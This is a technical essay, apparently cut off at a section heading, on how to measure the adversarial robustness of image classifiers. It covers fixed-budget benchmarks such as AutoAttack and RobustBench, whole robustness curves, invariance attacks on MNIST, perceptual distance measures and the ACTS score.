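AutoAttack measured lower robust accuracy than the defenders had reported for 48 of 49 deterministic networks from recent papers, and the gap exceeded ten percentage points for 13 of them. For the remaining network, the defenders had used 180 restarts of PGD and got a result 0.03 points lower than AutoAttack's. For an adversarially trained ImageNet network at an L-infinity budget of 4/255, AutoAttack measured 27.6% robust accuracy, compared with the reported 33.4%.

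### The RobustBench protocol

RobustBench fixes one budget for each dataset and norm. The budgets are 8/255 for L-infinity and 0.5 for L2 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 4/255 for L-infinity on ImageNet. Croce and colleagues took these values from earlier papers, reasoning that changes this small should not change the correct label.

The benchmark excludes networks that have zero gradients, contain random components or run an optimisation loop to classify an image, because these features often only mask gradients. The organisers rerun the evaluation themselves and also list a lower score if someone else's attack achieves one.

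AutoAttack issues a warning if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks, which is a sign of gradient masking. A network with a claimed robust accuracy of 52.4% triggered this warning. AutoAttack measured its robust accuracy at 18.5%, and Square Attack with 30 restarts lowered it to 7.4%.

### One point on a curve

The robustness-perturbation curve shows robust accuracy at every budget. If d(x) is the minimal perturbation of picture x, and is zero for a picture the network already mislabels, then

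ρ(ε) = the share of test pictures with d(x) > ε

The curve starts at ordinary accuracy and can only fall as the budget grows. A leaderboard score is its height at one budget.

Attacks that search for the smallest successful change, such as DeepFool, find one distance per image, and these distances are enough to plot the whole curve of accuracy against budget. An attack with a fixed budget, such as PGD, has to run several times per image, in a binary search for the smallest budget at which it succeeds. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends plotting the curve until accuracy reaches zero, because an attacker with no limit can replace the image with one of another class.

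Suppose two invented networks, A and B, classify the same ten pictures. In units of 1/255, their minimal perturbations under L-infinity are:

- Network A: 0, 0, 3, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 9
- Network B: 0, 0, 0, 1, 3, 7, 9, 10, 12, 14

Counting the distances above each budget gives the two curves:

| Budget | 0 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 80% | 80% | 70% | 30% | 10% | 0% |
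| Network B | 70% | 60% | 50% | 50% | 40% | 10% |

A leaderboard at 4/255 would correctly put A ahead by 20 points, and one at 8/255 would correctly put B ahead by 30.

The rankings of real networks also change with the budget. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) plotted accuracy against budget for 16 networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, a variant of adversarial training called TRADES beat the standard PGD version at a budget of 0.05 but lost to it at 0.15. However, both networks were trained for a budget of 8/255, or about 0.03, so TRADES lost at nearly five times the training budget.

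Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, found that robustness rankings can reverse at ordinary budgets. They compared four defended CIFAR-10 networks with the same small architecture. At a budget of 1/255, the adversarially trained network was the most robust, with 62% accuracy. At 8/255 it was the least robust, with 8%, and a network trained to minimise a provable bound on its loss was the most robust, with 27%. They also proved that, for any two disjoint finite sets of budgets, it is possible to construct data and two classifiers so that one classifier is more robust at every budget in the first set and the other is more robust at every budget in the second. The proof shows that reversals are possible, but not how common they are among networks people use.

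### Attack frontiers

*Adversarial Frontiers* tests how much this matters for current defences, using 20 CIFAR-10 and 10 ImageNet networks. Scionis, Melis and colleagues ran seven attacks that search for the smallest change, though not every attack supports every norm. One of them, APGDmin, is their adaptation of APGD that shrinks its budget after each success and expands it after each failure. They also aimed the attacks at each of the nine most likely wrong classes and, where an attack allows it, started them from five random points.

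The attack frontier takes, for every picture, the smallest distance that any attack in the pool found. This gives the lowest curve that the whole pool can produce. To rate a single attack or a combination, the paper uses the Attack Optimality Index (AOI), which comes from *AttackBench* (2024):

AOI = (c · E − area under the attack's curve) / (c · E − area under the frontier)

Here c is the accuracy on unaltered pictures, and E is the budget at which the frontier reaches zero. Both areas are measured up to E. The product c · E is the area that would remain if an attack never succeeded. For network A, c is 0.8 and E is 9, so c · E = 7.2. If the frontier matches the distances listed above exactly, the area under it is 4.8, a reduction of 2.4. A weaker attack that leaves an area of 5.1 gives a reduction of 2.1, so its AOI is 2.1 / 2.4 = 87.5%.

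Running the whole pool on every new network would take a lot of compute, so Scionis and colleagues looked for a combination that needed fewer queries. They counted each forward or backward pass through the network as one query and capped each run at 1,000 queries. Their algorithm starts with no attacks and repeatedly adds an attack or extends one already chosen, picking the change that raises average AOI most per extra query. They saved the combinations it reached at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries. For L-infinity, the smallest combination uses 3,200 queries for APGDmin and 800 for another attack, FMN. An earlier method, in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), also chose attacks automatically, but only for one fixed budget.

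The algorithm chose a combination of attacks using 17 of the networks, and Scionis and colleagues tested it on the 13 they had held out. Its average AOI differed by less than 0.4 percentage points between the two groups. With 12,000 queries, the combination matched or beat AutoAttack's AOI on all 13 held-out networks for L1, on 12 for L2 and on 10 for L-infinity.

This comparison somewhat favours the new method. AutoAttack doesn't produce a curve, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets and joined the results with straight lines, which overstate accuracy wherever the true curve falls below them. The frontier also comes from the same pool as the combination, so a high AOI means that the combination is nearly as strong as the pool, which may still miss smaller changes.

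At the standard L-infinity budgets, AutoAttack remains slightly stronger than the 12,000-query combination, which matched or beat it on only five of the 13 held-out networks and left accuracy 0.2 points higher on average. For L2, the combination did at least as well as AutoAttack on all 13. On one ImageNet network at an L2 budget of 3, AutoAttack left 20.3% accuracy and the combination left 15.5%, so AutoAttack overestimated the network's robust accuracy by almost five points.

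### Ranking defences by area

To rank networks without choosing a budget, Scionis and colleagues also define a defence frontier, built from the largest minimal perturbation for each picture across all the networks. The Defense Optimality Index (DOI) is the area under a network's curve divided by the area under this frontier.

The area under a robustness-perturbation curve equals the average minimal perturbation, because each picture adds to the curve's height only up to its own distance from the boundary. The average is 4.8 for network A and 5.6 for B. If both lists above give the pictures in the same order, the frontier's average is 6.5, so the DOI is 74% for A and 86% for B. Ranking networks by DOI is therefore the same as ranking them by average distance to the boundary, so adding a network to the comparison can change every DOI but not the order of the networks already there. Moosavi-Dezfooli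 and colleagues used a similar score in 2015, but they first divided each distance by the picture's norm.

Scionis and colleagues recomputed AutoAttack's rankings at ten budgets. Under L2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places somewhere in that range. Under L-infinity, all ten ImageNet networks moved by at least two. The table compares the ImageNet ranking at the standard budget with the DOI rankings, using the paper's labels for the networks:

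| ImageNet network | AutoAttack accuracy at 4/255 | Rank at 4/255 | L-infinity DOI | Rank by L-infinity DOI | Rank by L2 DOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3 | 53.9% | 1 | 75.0% | 4 | 5 |
| I9 | 53.8% | 2 | 83.9% | 1 | 2 |
| I10 | 53.0% | 3 | 82.0% | 2 | 3 |
| I4 | 51.3% | 4 | 79.5% | 3 | 1 |
| I2 | 46.0% | 5 | 65.9% | 6 | 4 |
| I1 | 45.2% | 6 | 74.1% | 5 | 6 |
| I8 | 39.1% | 7 | 61.9% | 7 | 8 |
| I6 | 32.2% | 8 | 50.9% | 8 | 7 |
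| I7 | 29.5% | 9 | 44.6% | 9 | 10 |
| I5 | 27.7% | 10 | 43.7% | 10 | 9 |

The L-infinity rankings are more similar than the headline result suggests. The bottom four networks keep their places, I1 and I2 swap, and only I3 moves far, dropping from first to fourth. Its lead at 4/255 was tiny, since a gap of 0.1 points is one picture in a test of 1,000. But I3 trails I9 by nearly nine points on DOI, so accuracy at the standard budget misses a real difference between them.

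Some changes in order also happen at budgets that few people would choose for a ranking. Under L-infinity, Scionis and colleagues found only one pair, I1 and I3, that changes order solely beyond the standard budget. The other reversals must therefore involve smaller budgets, where accuracy on unaltered images affects the result more.

The choice of norm can affect rankings more than the choice of budget. The CIFAR-10 network with the highest L-infinity DOI ranks 16th of 20 under L2. Another, trained against L1 attacks, ranks first under L1 and third under L2 but 16th under L-infinity. But on ImageNet, the top five networks are the same under L0, L1 and L2.

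Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that both frontiers depend on the attacks and networks in the pool, and that building the attack frontier requires advance runs that take a lot of compute. The pool contains only white-box attacks that use gradients, so it can't reliably evaluate a network with masked gradients. AutoAttack includes Square Attack for such cases.

### The case for a fixed budget

A fixed budget gives every research group the same test and defences a clear target. Most adversarial training also needs a budget, so a network's score far beyond that budget is weak evidence of whether the training worked. Croce and colleagues cite a critique of an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC, that faults it for testing networks under threat models they were not trained for and for using excessively large changes. A similar objection applies to a DOI ranking. It weights all budgets equally up to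 the largest distance in the comparison, so network B wins partly because it still classifies a few pictures correctly under changes of 10/255 or more.

The computation required is a weaker argument against measuring whole curves than it used to be. Risse and colleagues wrote in 2020 that curves for the best networks took a great deal of computation. On the held-out networks, AutoAttack uses up to 6,691 queries per picture to get one point on the L-infinity curve, whereas the largest combination in *Adversarial Frontiers* gets the whole curve with 12,000. The smallest combination can sometimes be enough to reject a new defence. More queries can only lower a curve, so if the new defence's curve after 4,000 queries already lies below an established defence's curve after 12,000, an evaluator can reject the new one without running more.

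A clear target can also distort training. Risse and colleagues studied two networks trained for a budget of 0.1, one on MNIST and one on a similar set of clothing pictures, and found that their curves change slope near that budget. They suggest this could be a sign of overfitting, in which training moves the boundary only just past the tested distance. Of 22 papers on robustness from three leading conferences in 2019 and 2020, 12 gave results for only one budget, which would not show such an effect.

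A fixed-budget score is a good test of whether a defence works as its designers claim. It is weaker evidence that one network is more robust than another, especially when their scores are close. Plotting accuracy across a range of budgets around the standard one would settle many of those cases.

### What the full curve can't repair

A curve removes the need to pick one budget, but someone still has to judge which part of it matters. To judge this, Risse and colleagues measured the smallest L-infinity distance between pictures of different classes, which was 0.88 on MNIST, 0.27 on CIFAR-10 and 0.07 on a set of German traffic signs. The midpoint between two traffic signs 0.07 apart is 0.035, or about 9/255, from each. A network can give that midpoint only one label, so no network can be robust on both pictures at that budget. On MNIST the same budget is far too small to cause such a conflict.

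Each norm also needs its own curve. Risse and colleagues proved that, for a single linear classifier, changing the norm only rescales the horizontal axis. But the curves of two linear classifiers can cross in one norm and not in another. For nonlinear networks, changing the norm can also change the curve's shape.

The horizontal axis is still the size of a pixel change, and each picture contributes only the distance to its nearest error. The curve therefore doesn't show how many directions lead to an error or how much work an attack needs. Dong and colleagues added a second curve to show the work, plotting accuracy against the number of attack steps or queries at a fixed budget. If one network's accuracy falls to zero after ten steps and another's after 100, both have a robust accuracy of zero at that budget, but the attack needs more steps against the second network.

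## Pixel distance and what an image shows

Robust accuracy and the minimal perturbation both rest on the assumption that a change within the budget leaves the picture showing the same thing. If a small change really did turn a picture of a cat into one of a dog, a network that kept answering "cat" would be wrong, yet its robust accuracy would not suffer. Many researchers argue that no Lp norm can support the assumption. Their argument has three steps:

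1. A norm is a sensible limit on an attacker only if a small norm means that the image still shows the same thing.
2. Two changes with the same norm can affect the content very differently. One may replace an object while the other is barely visible.
3. Every budget therefore lets in some changes that alter the content or shuts out some that don't, and it may do both.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, put this formally. They write O(x) for the label that people would give to a picture x. A distance is aligned with human labels if every picture is closer to all pictures of its own class than to any picture of another class:

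dist(x, x₁) < dist(x, x₂) whenever O(x₁) = O(x) and O(x₂) ≠ O(x)

Let ε* be the pixel distance from x to the nearest picture of another class. If pixel distance is misaligned at x, some picture x₁ of the same class as x is further away than ε*. A test with a budget below ε* doesn't include x₁, so a network can pass it and still mislabel x₁. Raising the budget above ε* brings in the nearest picture of the other class, which a network that is robust at that budget must mislabel.

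They also proved that an aligned distance is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. Given one labelled example of each class, an aligned distance would classify any new picture correctly, because the nearest example would always have the right label. The proof does not rule out imperfect distances that are still better than the Lp norms. Alignment requires any two photographs of goldfinches to be closer to each other than either is to any photograph of another bird, which is much stricter than what is needed to limit small changes to a single picture.

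### Shifts, colours and swapped objects

Shifting an image slightly can produce a change with a very large norm. Suppose an image consists of alternating black and white vertical stripes, each one pixel wide. Shifting it sideways by one pixel turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black. For an ImageNet-sized image, this change has an L-infinity norm of 1 and an L2 norm of 388, the largest possible values, though a person sees the same stripes.

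Photographs are smoother, but distorting one can still change its pixel values greatly. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) applied dozens of distortions to an ImageNet photograph of a lionfish. The largest change to any pixel value (the L-infinity norm) was 0.75 of the range for a change of perspective, compared with 0.90 when the whole photograph was replaced with one of another class. It was 0.55 for a shift in hue and 0.18 for even a mild change of colour balance, which is more than eleven times the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255.

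Geometric changes such as rotations and shifts can cause networks to make mistakes. Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard introduced the ManiFool algorithm in 2018 and ran it on ImageNet networks. It searches for the smallest geometric transformation that changes a network's prediction, and scores the network by how far the image has to be transformed. A test with a pixel budget of 4/255 would exclude most of these transformations.

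The opposite error occurs when a change with a modest norm alters the content. Tramèr and colleagues replaced the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, an L2 change of 19, and a hermit crab with a strawberry, an L2 change of 22. Random noise with the same L2 norm was imperceptible. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, has a similar example. Removing a tennis ball from a photograph took an L2 change of 23.2, less than the 24.3 of a nearly invisible change to the same picture. Jacobsen and colleagues concede that the case is ambiguous, because the photograph also contained a strawberry.

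Repainting a patch of 37 × 37 pixels alters 4,107 values, and if each moves by about 0.3, the L2 length of the change is 0.3 × √4,107, or about 19. A change of the same length spread evenly over all 150,528 values in the image moves each by less than 13/255. A norm adds up changes without regard to where they fall, so any dataset with small objects will contain cases where repainting an object has the same L2 length as a small change to every pixel.

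However, an L2 change of 19 is far beyond the usual budgets. At an L2 budget of 3, an attacker could repaint only a patch of about 6 × 6 pixels in this way, which is rarely enough to replace an object. For L-infinity, Tramèr and colleagues cite a perturbation of 16/255 that can make a picture of a cat look like a printed shower curtain, another ImageNet class, and changes of 25/255 that reliably mislead people on CIFAR-10. Both are larger than the standard budgets of 4/255 and 8/255, but some CIFAR-10 defences aim for robustness at 32/255, which is large enough to change what people see in an image.

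The evidence for the two halves of the third step therefore differs in strength. Standard perturbation budgets clearly exclude many harmless changes, but the evidence that they allow changes to an image's true class is much weaker, at least for natural photographs.

### When the class changes and the answer doesn't

An invariance-based adversarial example is a picture altered so that its true class changes while the network's answer stays the same. An ordinary adversarial example exploits a network's sensitivity to differences that don't matter, whereas an invariance-based one exploits its failure to react to differences that do. (Such a picture lies inside the region that the network assigns to a class, although people would put it elsewhere.)

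The extreme case is a classifier that gives every picture the same label. It is perfectly stable because no change alters its prediction, but it misses every change of class. Jacobsen and colleagues add a more realistic case from MNIST, whose pixels are mostly close to black or white. A classifier can first set every pixel value above 0.5 to 1 and every other value to 0. This makes it highly robust in L-infinity, because a change of 0.4 rarely moves a pixel across the threshold. But if someone adds grey strokes of brightness 0.4 that turn a 1 into a 4 for a human reader, the thresholding erases them.

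They also built a classifier that is nearly perfect on ordinary test data for telling apart points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. The classifier measures a point's length from only 490 of its coordinates and compares the result with a cut-off between the two radii. A typical point on the inner sphere has a length of about 0.99 in those 490 coordinates and 0.14 in the ten it ignores. An invariance attack raises the ignored part to 0.84, which makes the total length 1.3. The point then belongs to the outer sphere, but the classifier's output does not change. On the outer sphere, an ordinary attack moves length into the ignored coordinates until the classifier outputs "inner", while the point stays on the outer sphere. Each kind of attack works on only one of the spheres, so testing with either alone would miss half of the errors.

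#### The MNIST experiments

To test real networks, both papers used an attack that never consults a network:

1. Take a digit from the test set and all training digits with a different label.
2. Rotate, shift, shear and resize the training digits slightly, which should not change their labels, and pick the version closest to the original.
3. Alter the original toward that version. The L0 attack copies only those groups of pixels that seem to matter for the new digit, about 25 of the 784 on average. The L-infinity attack moves pixels toward the target by up to the budget, 0.3 or 0.4.

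Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. Tramèr and colleagues report that the L0 attack changed the human label on 55 of 100 digits, and the L-infinity attack on 21 at a budget of 0.3 and 37 at 0.4. When one of the researchers edited 50 digits by hand at 0.4, the success rate rose to 88%. They define success as at least 70% of the labellers agreeing on a new label. At that threshold, the 2019 text gives 48 successes for L0, 34 digits that kept their label and 18 without a consensus. These counts cover all 100 digits, so the figure of 55 seems to include every digit whose most common label changed, even without a consensus.

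The networks' labels were then compared with the human labels on the successful examples only. In the table, ABS and Binary-ABS compare a picture with a learned model of each digit, and Binary-ABS thresholds the pixels first. L0 Sparse is a defence against L0 changes.

| Agreement with the new human label | L0 attack | L-infinity attack, 0.3 | L-infinity attack, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 80% | 33% | 51% |
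| ABS | 58% | 14% | 18% |
| Adversarial training, L-infinity budget 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Binary-ABS | 47% | 0% | 8% |
| L0 Sparse | 38% | 19% | 27% |
| Adversarial training, L2 budget 2 | 27% | 5% | 19% |

Every defended network did worse than the undefended one, although some results come from testing a defence outside the norm or budget it was built for. Agreement is lower at 0.3 than at 0.4 because a smaller change to the image is less likely to alter a network's prediction.

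The comparison depends heavily on the undefended network. In the 2019 paper, the undefended baseline agreed with people on only 54% of the L0 examples, slightly less than ABS and the L-infinity-trained network, and on none of the L-infinity examples. The L-infinity column at 0.3 is also based on about 21 digits, so the undefended network's 33% represents seven digits.

A second experiment is better evidence that norm training itself causes the fault. Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of networks with L-infinity budgets from 0 to 0.4 and found that agreement with people fell as the budget rose. Even networks trained for budgets below 0.1 were more vulnerable to the invariance attacks than an undefended network. The unwanted invariance also extended beyond the training budget, where ordinary robustness mostly disappears. For example, a network trained at 0.2 did worse than an undefended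 one on invariance attacks of 0.3 and more.

#### A certificate for the wrong label

The attack also affected a defence proven to be at least 87% accurate on MNIST under any L-infinity change of up to 0.4. On the 100 automatically altered digits, the network's predictions matched the original labels 96% of the time but the human labels only 63%. On the digits altered by hand, they matched the human labels 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it guarantees only that the prediction stays the same, not that the original label is still right.

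A network can ignore real changes of class and still score well on the test set. Tramèr and colleagues explain this with features that predict the class in the dataset but do not define it. In their simplest example, the first feature is +0.5 or −0.5 and determines the true class. The second is +1 or −1 and nearly always has the same sign as the first in the collected data, but the reason for the match would hardly ever hold outside that data. A classifier that uses only the second feature is accurate and withstands changes of up to 0.99. A change of just over 0.5 to the first feature alters the true class but not the classifier's output. MNIST may contain similar features because its digits are centred and cleaned up. For instance, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8.

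If that is the cause, more varied training data should help, and it partly did. Networks trained on rotated and shifted digits agreed with people more often, but those trained for large L-infinity budgets still did worse than an undefended network.

All of these measurements come from MNIST. Tramèr and colleagues chose it because it was the only dataset on which networks withstood large changes, and they expect the same trade-off elsewhere once stronger defences exist. For ImageNet they give illustrations, such as the goldfinch and the pineapple, but no counts. They also mention a seemingly contrary result, that it is hard to find two pictures of different classes with nearly the same logits in norm-robust networks. That result concerns the logits rather than the final answer and allows changes of any size, so it doesn't contradict the MNIST findings. It does suggest that norm training makes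 a network's internal representation of a picture more sensitive to content, even when its final answer stays the same through changes that should alter it.

### Learned perceptual distances

One response is to replace the norm with a distance that fits human perception better. LPIPS and DISTS pass two pictures through a trained network and compare the activations, and DISTS is designed to treat structure and texture separately. A shift in position or a slight blur changes many pixel values but leaves most of these activations similar. DreamSim, a later distance, was tuned on a large set of human judgements about which pictures look alike. For the lionfish photograph, the DreamSim distance was 0.03 for the change of perspective and 0.64 for the replacement by another class.

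A learned distance is itself a neural network, and Muthukumar and colleagues point out that researchers have found adversarial attacks on all such distances. A small, deliberately chosen change can therefore distort the measured similarity between two pictures, and an attacker limited to an LPIPS budget could look for a visible change with a tiny LPIPS distance. Some versions, including R-LPIPS and LipSim, are designed to resist these attacks, but an evaluator still has to establish the robustness of the distance before using it to measure the robustness of anything else.

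Learned distances are also harder to use in practice. PGD can quickly and exactly project a perturbation back into an Lp budget, but the changes permitted by a learned distance form an irregular, non-convex set. An attack can therefore only approximate the projection, and usually does so slowly.

#### The same L1 budget, spread out

Learned distances are less risky for measuring attacks that were not designed to exploit them. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, used LPIPS and DISTS in this way to study how much attacks within an L1 budget can vary. On ImageNet, they set the budget at 20. An attacker could use all of it by raising 20 values from zero to full brightness, or by changing at least 1,275 values by no more than 4/255 each.

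L1 attacks tend to choose a few large changes. To find out whether they need to, Shirian and colleagues added a second limit, a cap c on the change to any single value:

‖δ‖₁ ≤ B and ‖δ‖∞ ≤ c

They ran three existing attacks on six undefended networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and lowered the cap in stages from 1 to 2/255. In all 18 combinations, the attack kept at least 95% of its original success with a cap of 32/255 or tighter. For APGD against ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a cap of 4/255 lowered the success rate only from 89.0% to 85.0%.

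At that cap, the median LPIPS distance from the original image nevertheless fell by about 68% and the median DISTS distance by about 62%. For FMN, at a cap of 8/255, the falls were 38% and 33%. To check whether the capped attacks had just used less of the budget, Shirian and colleagues also reran the uncapped APGD attack at the L1 length each successful capped attack had used. The median largest change to any value was still 0.46 without the cap, compared with 0.016 with it. They did not match L1 lengths for the LPIPS and DISTS comparison, and they caution that the lower distances are not evidence that people can't see the changes. Even so, the results are good support for the second step of the argument, because two attacks with the same norm and nearly the same success can alter an image in very different ways.

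The result doesn't fully extend to defended networks. When Shirian and colleagues tested an ImageNet network adversarially trained for L-infinity, every cap they tried reduced APGD's success by more than 5%. This is plausible, since such training prepares a network for small changes to many values, which leaves it easier to attack with large changes to a few.

### Weighing a change by its direction

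Muthukumar and colleagues propose a distance that needs no trained network. Projected displacement (PD) scores a change by how far it moves a picture toward another class. A direction u is unsafe at a picture x if moving far enough along it changes the true label, and g(x, u) is the distance at which that happens. The score of a change δ is

PD(x, δ) = the largest value, over all unsafe directions u, of max(⟨δ, u⟩, 0) / g(x, u)

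where ⟨δ, u⟩ is the length of δ measured along u. A score above 1 is a warning that the change may have altered the class. With the exact score, the true labelling never changes under any δ that scores 1 or less, so perfect robustness at that threshold would not require a single wrong answer. No Lp budget large enough to be interesting has this property.

Nobody knows the true class boundaries, so the practical version uses training images. For ImageNet, it picks 50 varied images from each class and treats the direction from x to each image in the other 999 classes as unsafe, for a total of 49,950 unsafe directions. It assumes that the label changes halfway between x and each of these images.

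Suppose the only picture of another class lies 10 units away, so that g is 5. A change with an L2 norm of 4 straight toward that picture scores 4 / 5 = 0.8. A change with the same norm scores 0.4 if it is 60 degrees off that direction, and zero if it is at a right angle or points the opposite way. Doubling the first change to a norm of 8 raises its score to 1.6, which is past the threshold.

The lionfish photograph gives a real case. DreamSim is included for comparison, with 0.25 as the paper's rough threshold for a high score:

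| Change to the lionfish photograph | L-infinity norm | PD score | DreamSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement by a picture of another class | 0.90 | 3.30 | 0.64 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Motion blur | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| JPEG compression | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Change of perspective | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| Shift in hue | 0.55 | 1.53 | 0.36 |
| Snow | 0.82 | 2.53 | 0.53 |

L-infinity rates heavy noise almost as high as replacing the fish. PD separates the two easily, because noise has no particular direction and so does little to move the image toward any other picture. But PD gives high scores to the harmless shift in hue and to extra brightness, which scores 1.41. This is probably because both change large areas of the picture in the same way, as the difference between two photographs also does.

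Muthukumar and colleagues found the same pattern on a larger scale when they applied 150 combinations of distortion and severity to 5,000 ImageNet validation pictures. Many harmless distortions had average L-infinity norms as large as those of real class changes, so no L-infinity limit could separate the two. With either PD or DreamSim, a limit could exclude the class changes and keep most of the distortions. Weather effects such as snow and fog remained the main exception.

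However, the changes of class in this test were easy to catch because each replaced one whole photograph with another. The goldfinch-for-pineapple swap is harder to catch. A change of length 19 can score above 1 only if one of the selected pictures of another class lies within 38 units of the original, an average difference of about 25/255 per pixel value. Few pairs of unrelated photographs are that similar, so the swap would probably get a safe PD score. A variant that counts only the main object's pixels might do better. On one picture, it raised the score of a foreground change from 0.68 to 1.78 and lowered the score of a background change from 1.4 to zero.

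#### Defended networks under projected displacement

Muthukumar and colleagues also tested six ImageNet networks from RobustBench. They attacked each with AutoAttack at an L-infinity budget of 16/255, then shrank the changes until they also met a limit on PD. Accuracy rose for every network. The best one, ConvNeXt-L, went from 25% to 32%. The ranking changed slightly. XCiT-L12 was last under L-infinity alone, with 4%, but rose to 17% and overtook a network that went from 5% to 13%.

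They read the rise as a sign that the PD limit removes unsafe changes, which is doubtful for two reasons. First, in the paper's notation the limit on the PD score is also 16/255, or about 0.06, far below the threshold of 1 that separates safe changes from unsafe ones. Second, shrinking a finished attack weakens it. Shirian and colleagues measured this effect on CIFAR-10 with their own cap. When they clipped finished APGD attacks to the cap, 46.7% succeeded, compared with 92.2% when the attack respected the cap at every step. For FMN the figures were 3.8% and 91.9%. Muthukumar and colleagues acknowledge that an attack adapted to PD would often give lower accuracies. Such an attack is feasible because the set of changes permitted under PD is convex, and the new ranking is provisional until someone runs one.

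### Attacks not seen in training

A defence built for one norm may give no protection against other kinds of change, and a test that uses the same norm can't detect this. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang et al., 2023) evaluates networks on distortions they were not trained to resist. Such a test requires only a varied set of changes that clearly preserve the image's content, not a perfect measure of distance.

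The choice of changes still matters, because a developer who knows which ones will be tested can train for them. Muthukumar and colleagues cite earlier work on ImageNet-C, a standard collection of blurred, noisy and otherwise distorted pictures, which found that networks trained on distortions can overfit to the types they have seen. Researchers responded by collecting ten new types. Robustness can also fail to carry over to a larger budget in the same norm. On MNIST, a network adversarially trained at 0.3 has very little robustness at 0.4.

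### The case for norms

The best argument for norms is that they set a minimum requirement. Perturbations of size 4/255 almost never change a person's answer on ImageNet, so a network that changes its answer has made a mistake, even if the norm matches perception poorly at larger sizes. The ImageNet results in *Adversarial Frontiers* show that networks still often fail this test. Despite their criticism, Jacobsen and colleagues call norm robustness a useful benchmark task.

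A norm is also easy to check. Anyone can compute it without training data or a second network, an attack can stay exactly within a norm bound, and a certificate can cover every change within that bound. Learned distances lack most of these advantages. PD is still convex, but its ImageNet version requires storing 50,000 pictures, about 7.5 billion numbers, and its scores depend on which pictures the evaluator selects.

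This defence works for norms as a test at small budgets. It is less convincing for norms as a training target, because the MNIST networks became too rigid even when trained at modest budgets, and their higher norm scores did not reveal this. Nobody has yet measured whether ImageNet networks trained at 4/255 have the same fault. Researchers could settle this by editing objects in photographs, asking people for the new labels, and comparing defended and undefended networks of the same architecture on the edited images.

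## How fast an attack reaches the boundary

As an attack changes a picture, the network's output for the correct class falls and its output for another class rises, until the second exceeds the first. The Adversarial Converging Time Score (ACTS) of Wang and colleagues estimates how soon this happens. They proposed it as a faster and more accurate alternative to CLEVER. Unlike a CLEVER score, a picture's ACTS depends on the attack, so the same picture can have different scores under FGSM and PGD.

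### Surfaces that meet

Wang and colleagues treat each class output as a surface over the input space. If a network had only two input values, each surface would be a landscape whose height at any point was the output for that input. For ImageNet, the input space has 150,528 dimensions instead of two. A network with 1,000 classes has 1,000 surfaces, and each picture has one height on each of them.

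In ACTS, each class has a surface whose height is the loss for that class, so the lowest surface gives the predicted class. An attack moves the picture through the input space, which changes all the heights. The prediction switches where another surface meets that of the predicted class, and these points form the decision boundary. Because the surfaces curve, the same pixel change can shift the heights a lot for one picture and hardly at all for another.

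Finding the meeting point is hard, but one run of the network gives the current gap between two surfaces, and gradients show how quickly an attack is closing it. ACTS divides the gap by the closing speed:

ACTS = the smallest value, over all rival classes j, of (yⱼ − yₜ) / (sₜ − sⱼ)

Here yₜ is the loss for the predicted class t, yⱼ is the loss for a rival class j, and sₜ and sⱼ are the rates at which the attack changes these losses. A good attack raises the predicted class's loss and lowers the rival's, so sₜ is positive and sⱼ is negative.

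Suppose a network labels a picture "goldfinch" with a loss of 0.2, while the loss for "brambling" is 2.2, a gap of 2. If the attack raises the goldfinch loss at a speed of 30 and lowers the brambling loss at a speed of 10, the gap closes at a speed of 30 + 10 = 40, which takes a time of 2 / 40 = 0.05. Suppose also that the loss for "house finch" is 3.2 and falls at a speed of 70. This gap is 3, but it closes at a speed of 100, which takes a time of 0.03. The picture's score is the shorter time, 0.03, even though brambling started closer.

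If the closing speed for a rival is zero or negative, the formula replaces the ratio with a maximum value, C. This happens, for example, when the attack raises the rival's loss faster than the predicted class's. An attack may still succeed in this case, contrary to what Wang and colleagues write, because the speeds describe only the surfaces' slopes in one direction at the original picture, and the gap may start to close further on.

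### Where the speeds come from

The speeds come from the Jacobian, a table with one row for each class and one column for each input value. Each row is the gradient of that class's loss with respect to the picture. If an attack makes a change δ, the speed for class j is approximately

sⱼ ≈ (Jⱼ · δ) / ‖δ‖

where Jⱼ is the row for class j. The numerator is the predicted change in the loss, and the denominator is the size of the pixel change. Wang and colleagues compute only the rows for the predicted class and the ten most likely wrong classes. Extending this to 20 or 50 wrong classes made almost no difference to their results.

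FGSM makes one step, so it has one direction and one speed per class. BIM and PGD change direction as they go, and for these attacks ACTS averages the speeds over the steps:

sⱼ ≈ (1/N) × the sum over steps q of (Jⱼ · δ_q) / ‖δ_q‖

For example, if the three steps of an attack close a gap of 2 at speeds of 40, 30 and 20, the average speed is 30 and the time is 2 / 30, or about 0.067.

Wang and colleagues first tried the score on a small two-layer network trained to imitate a logical AND. Its two inputs run from 0 to 1, and the correct output is 1 only when both are at least 0.5. Under FGSM, scores were low near the boundary and highest at the corner where both inputs equal 1. This is a sanity check rather than strong evidence, because the corner is also the point furthest from the boundary, so ordinary distance would show a similar pattern.

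### The time is a distance

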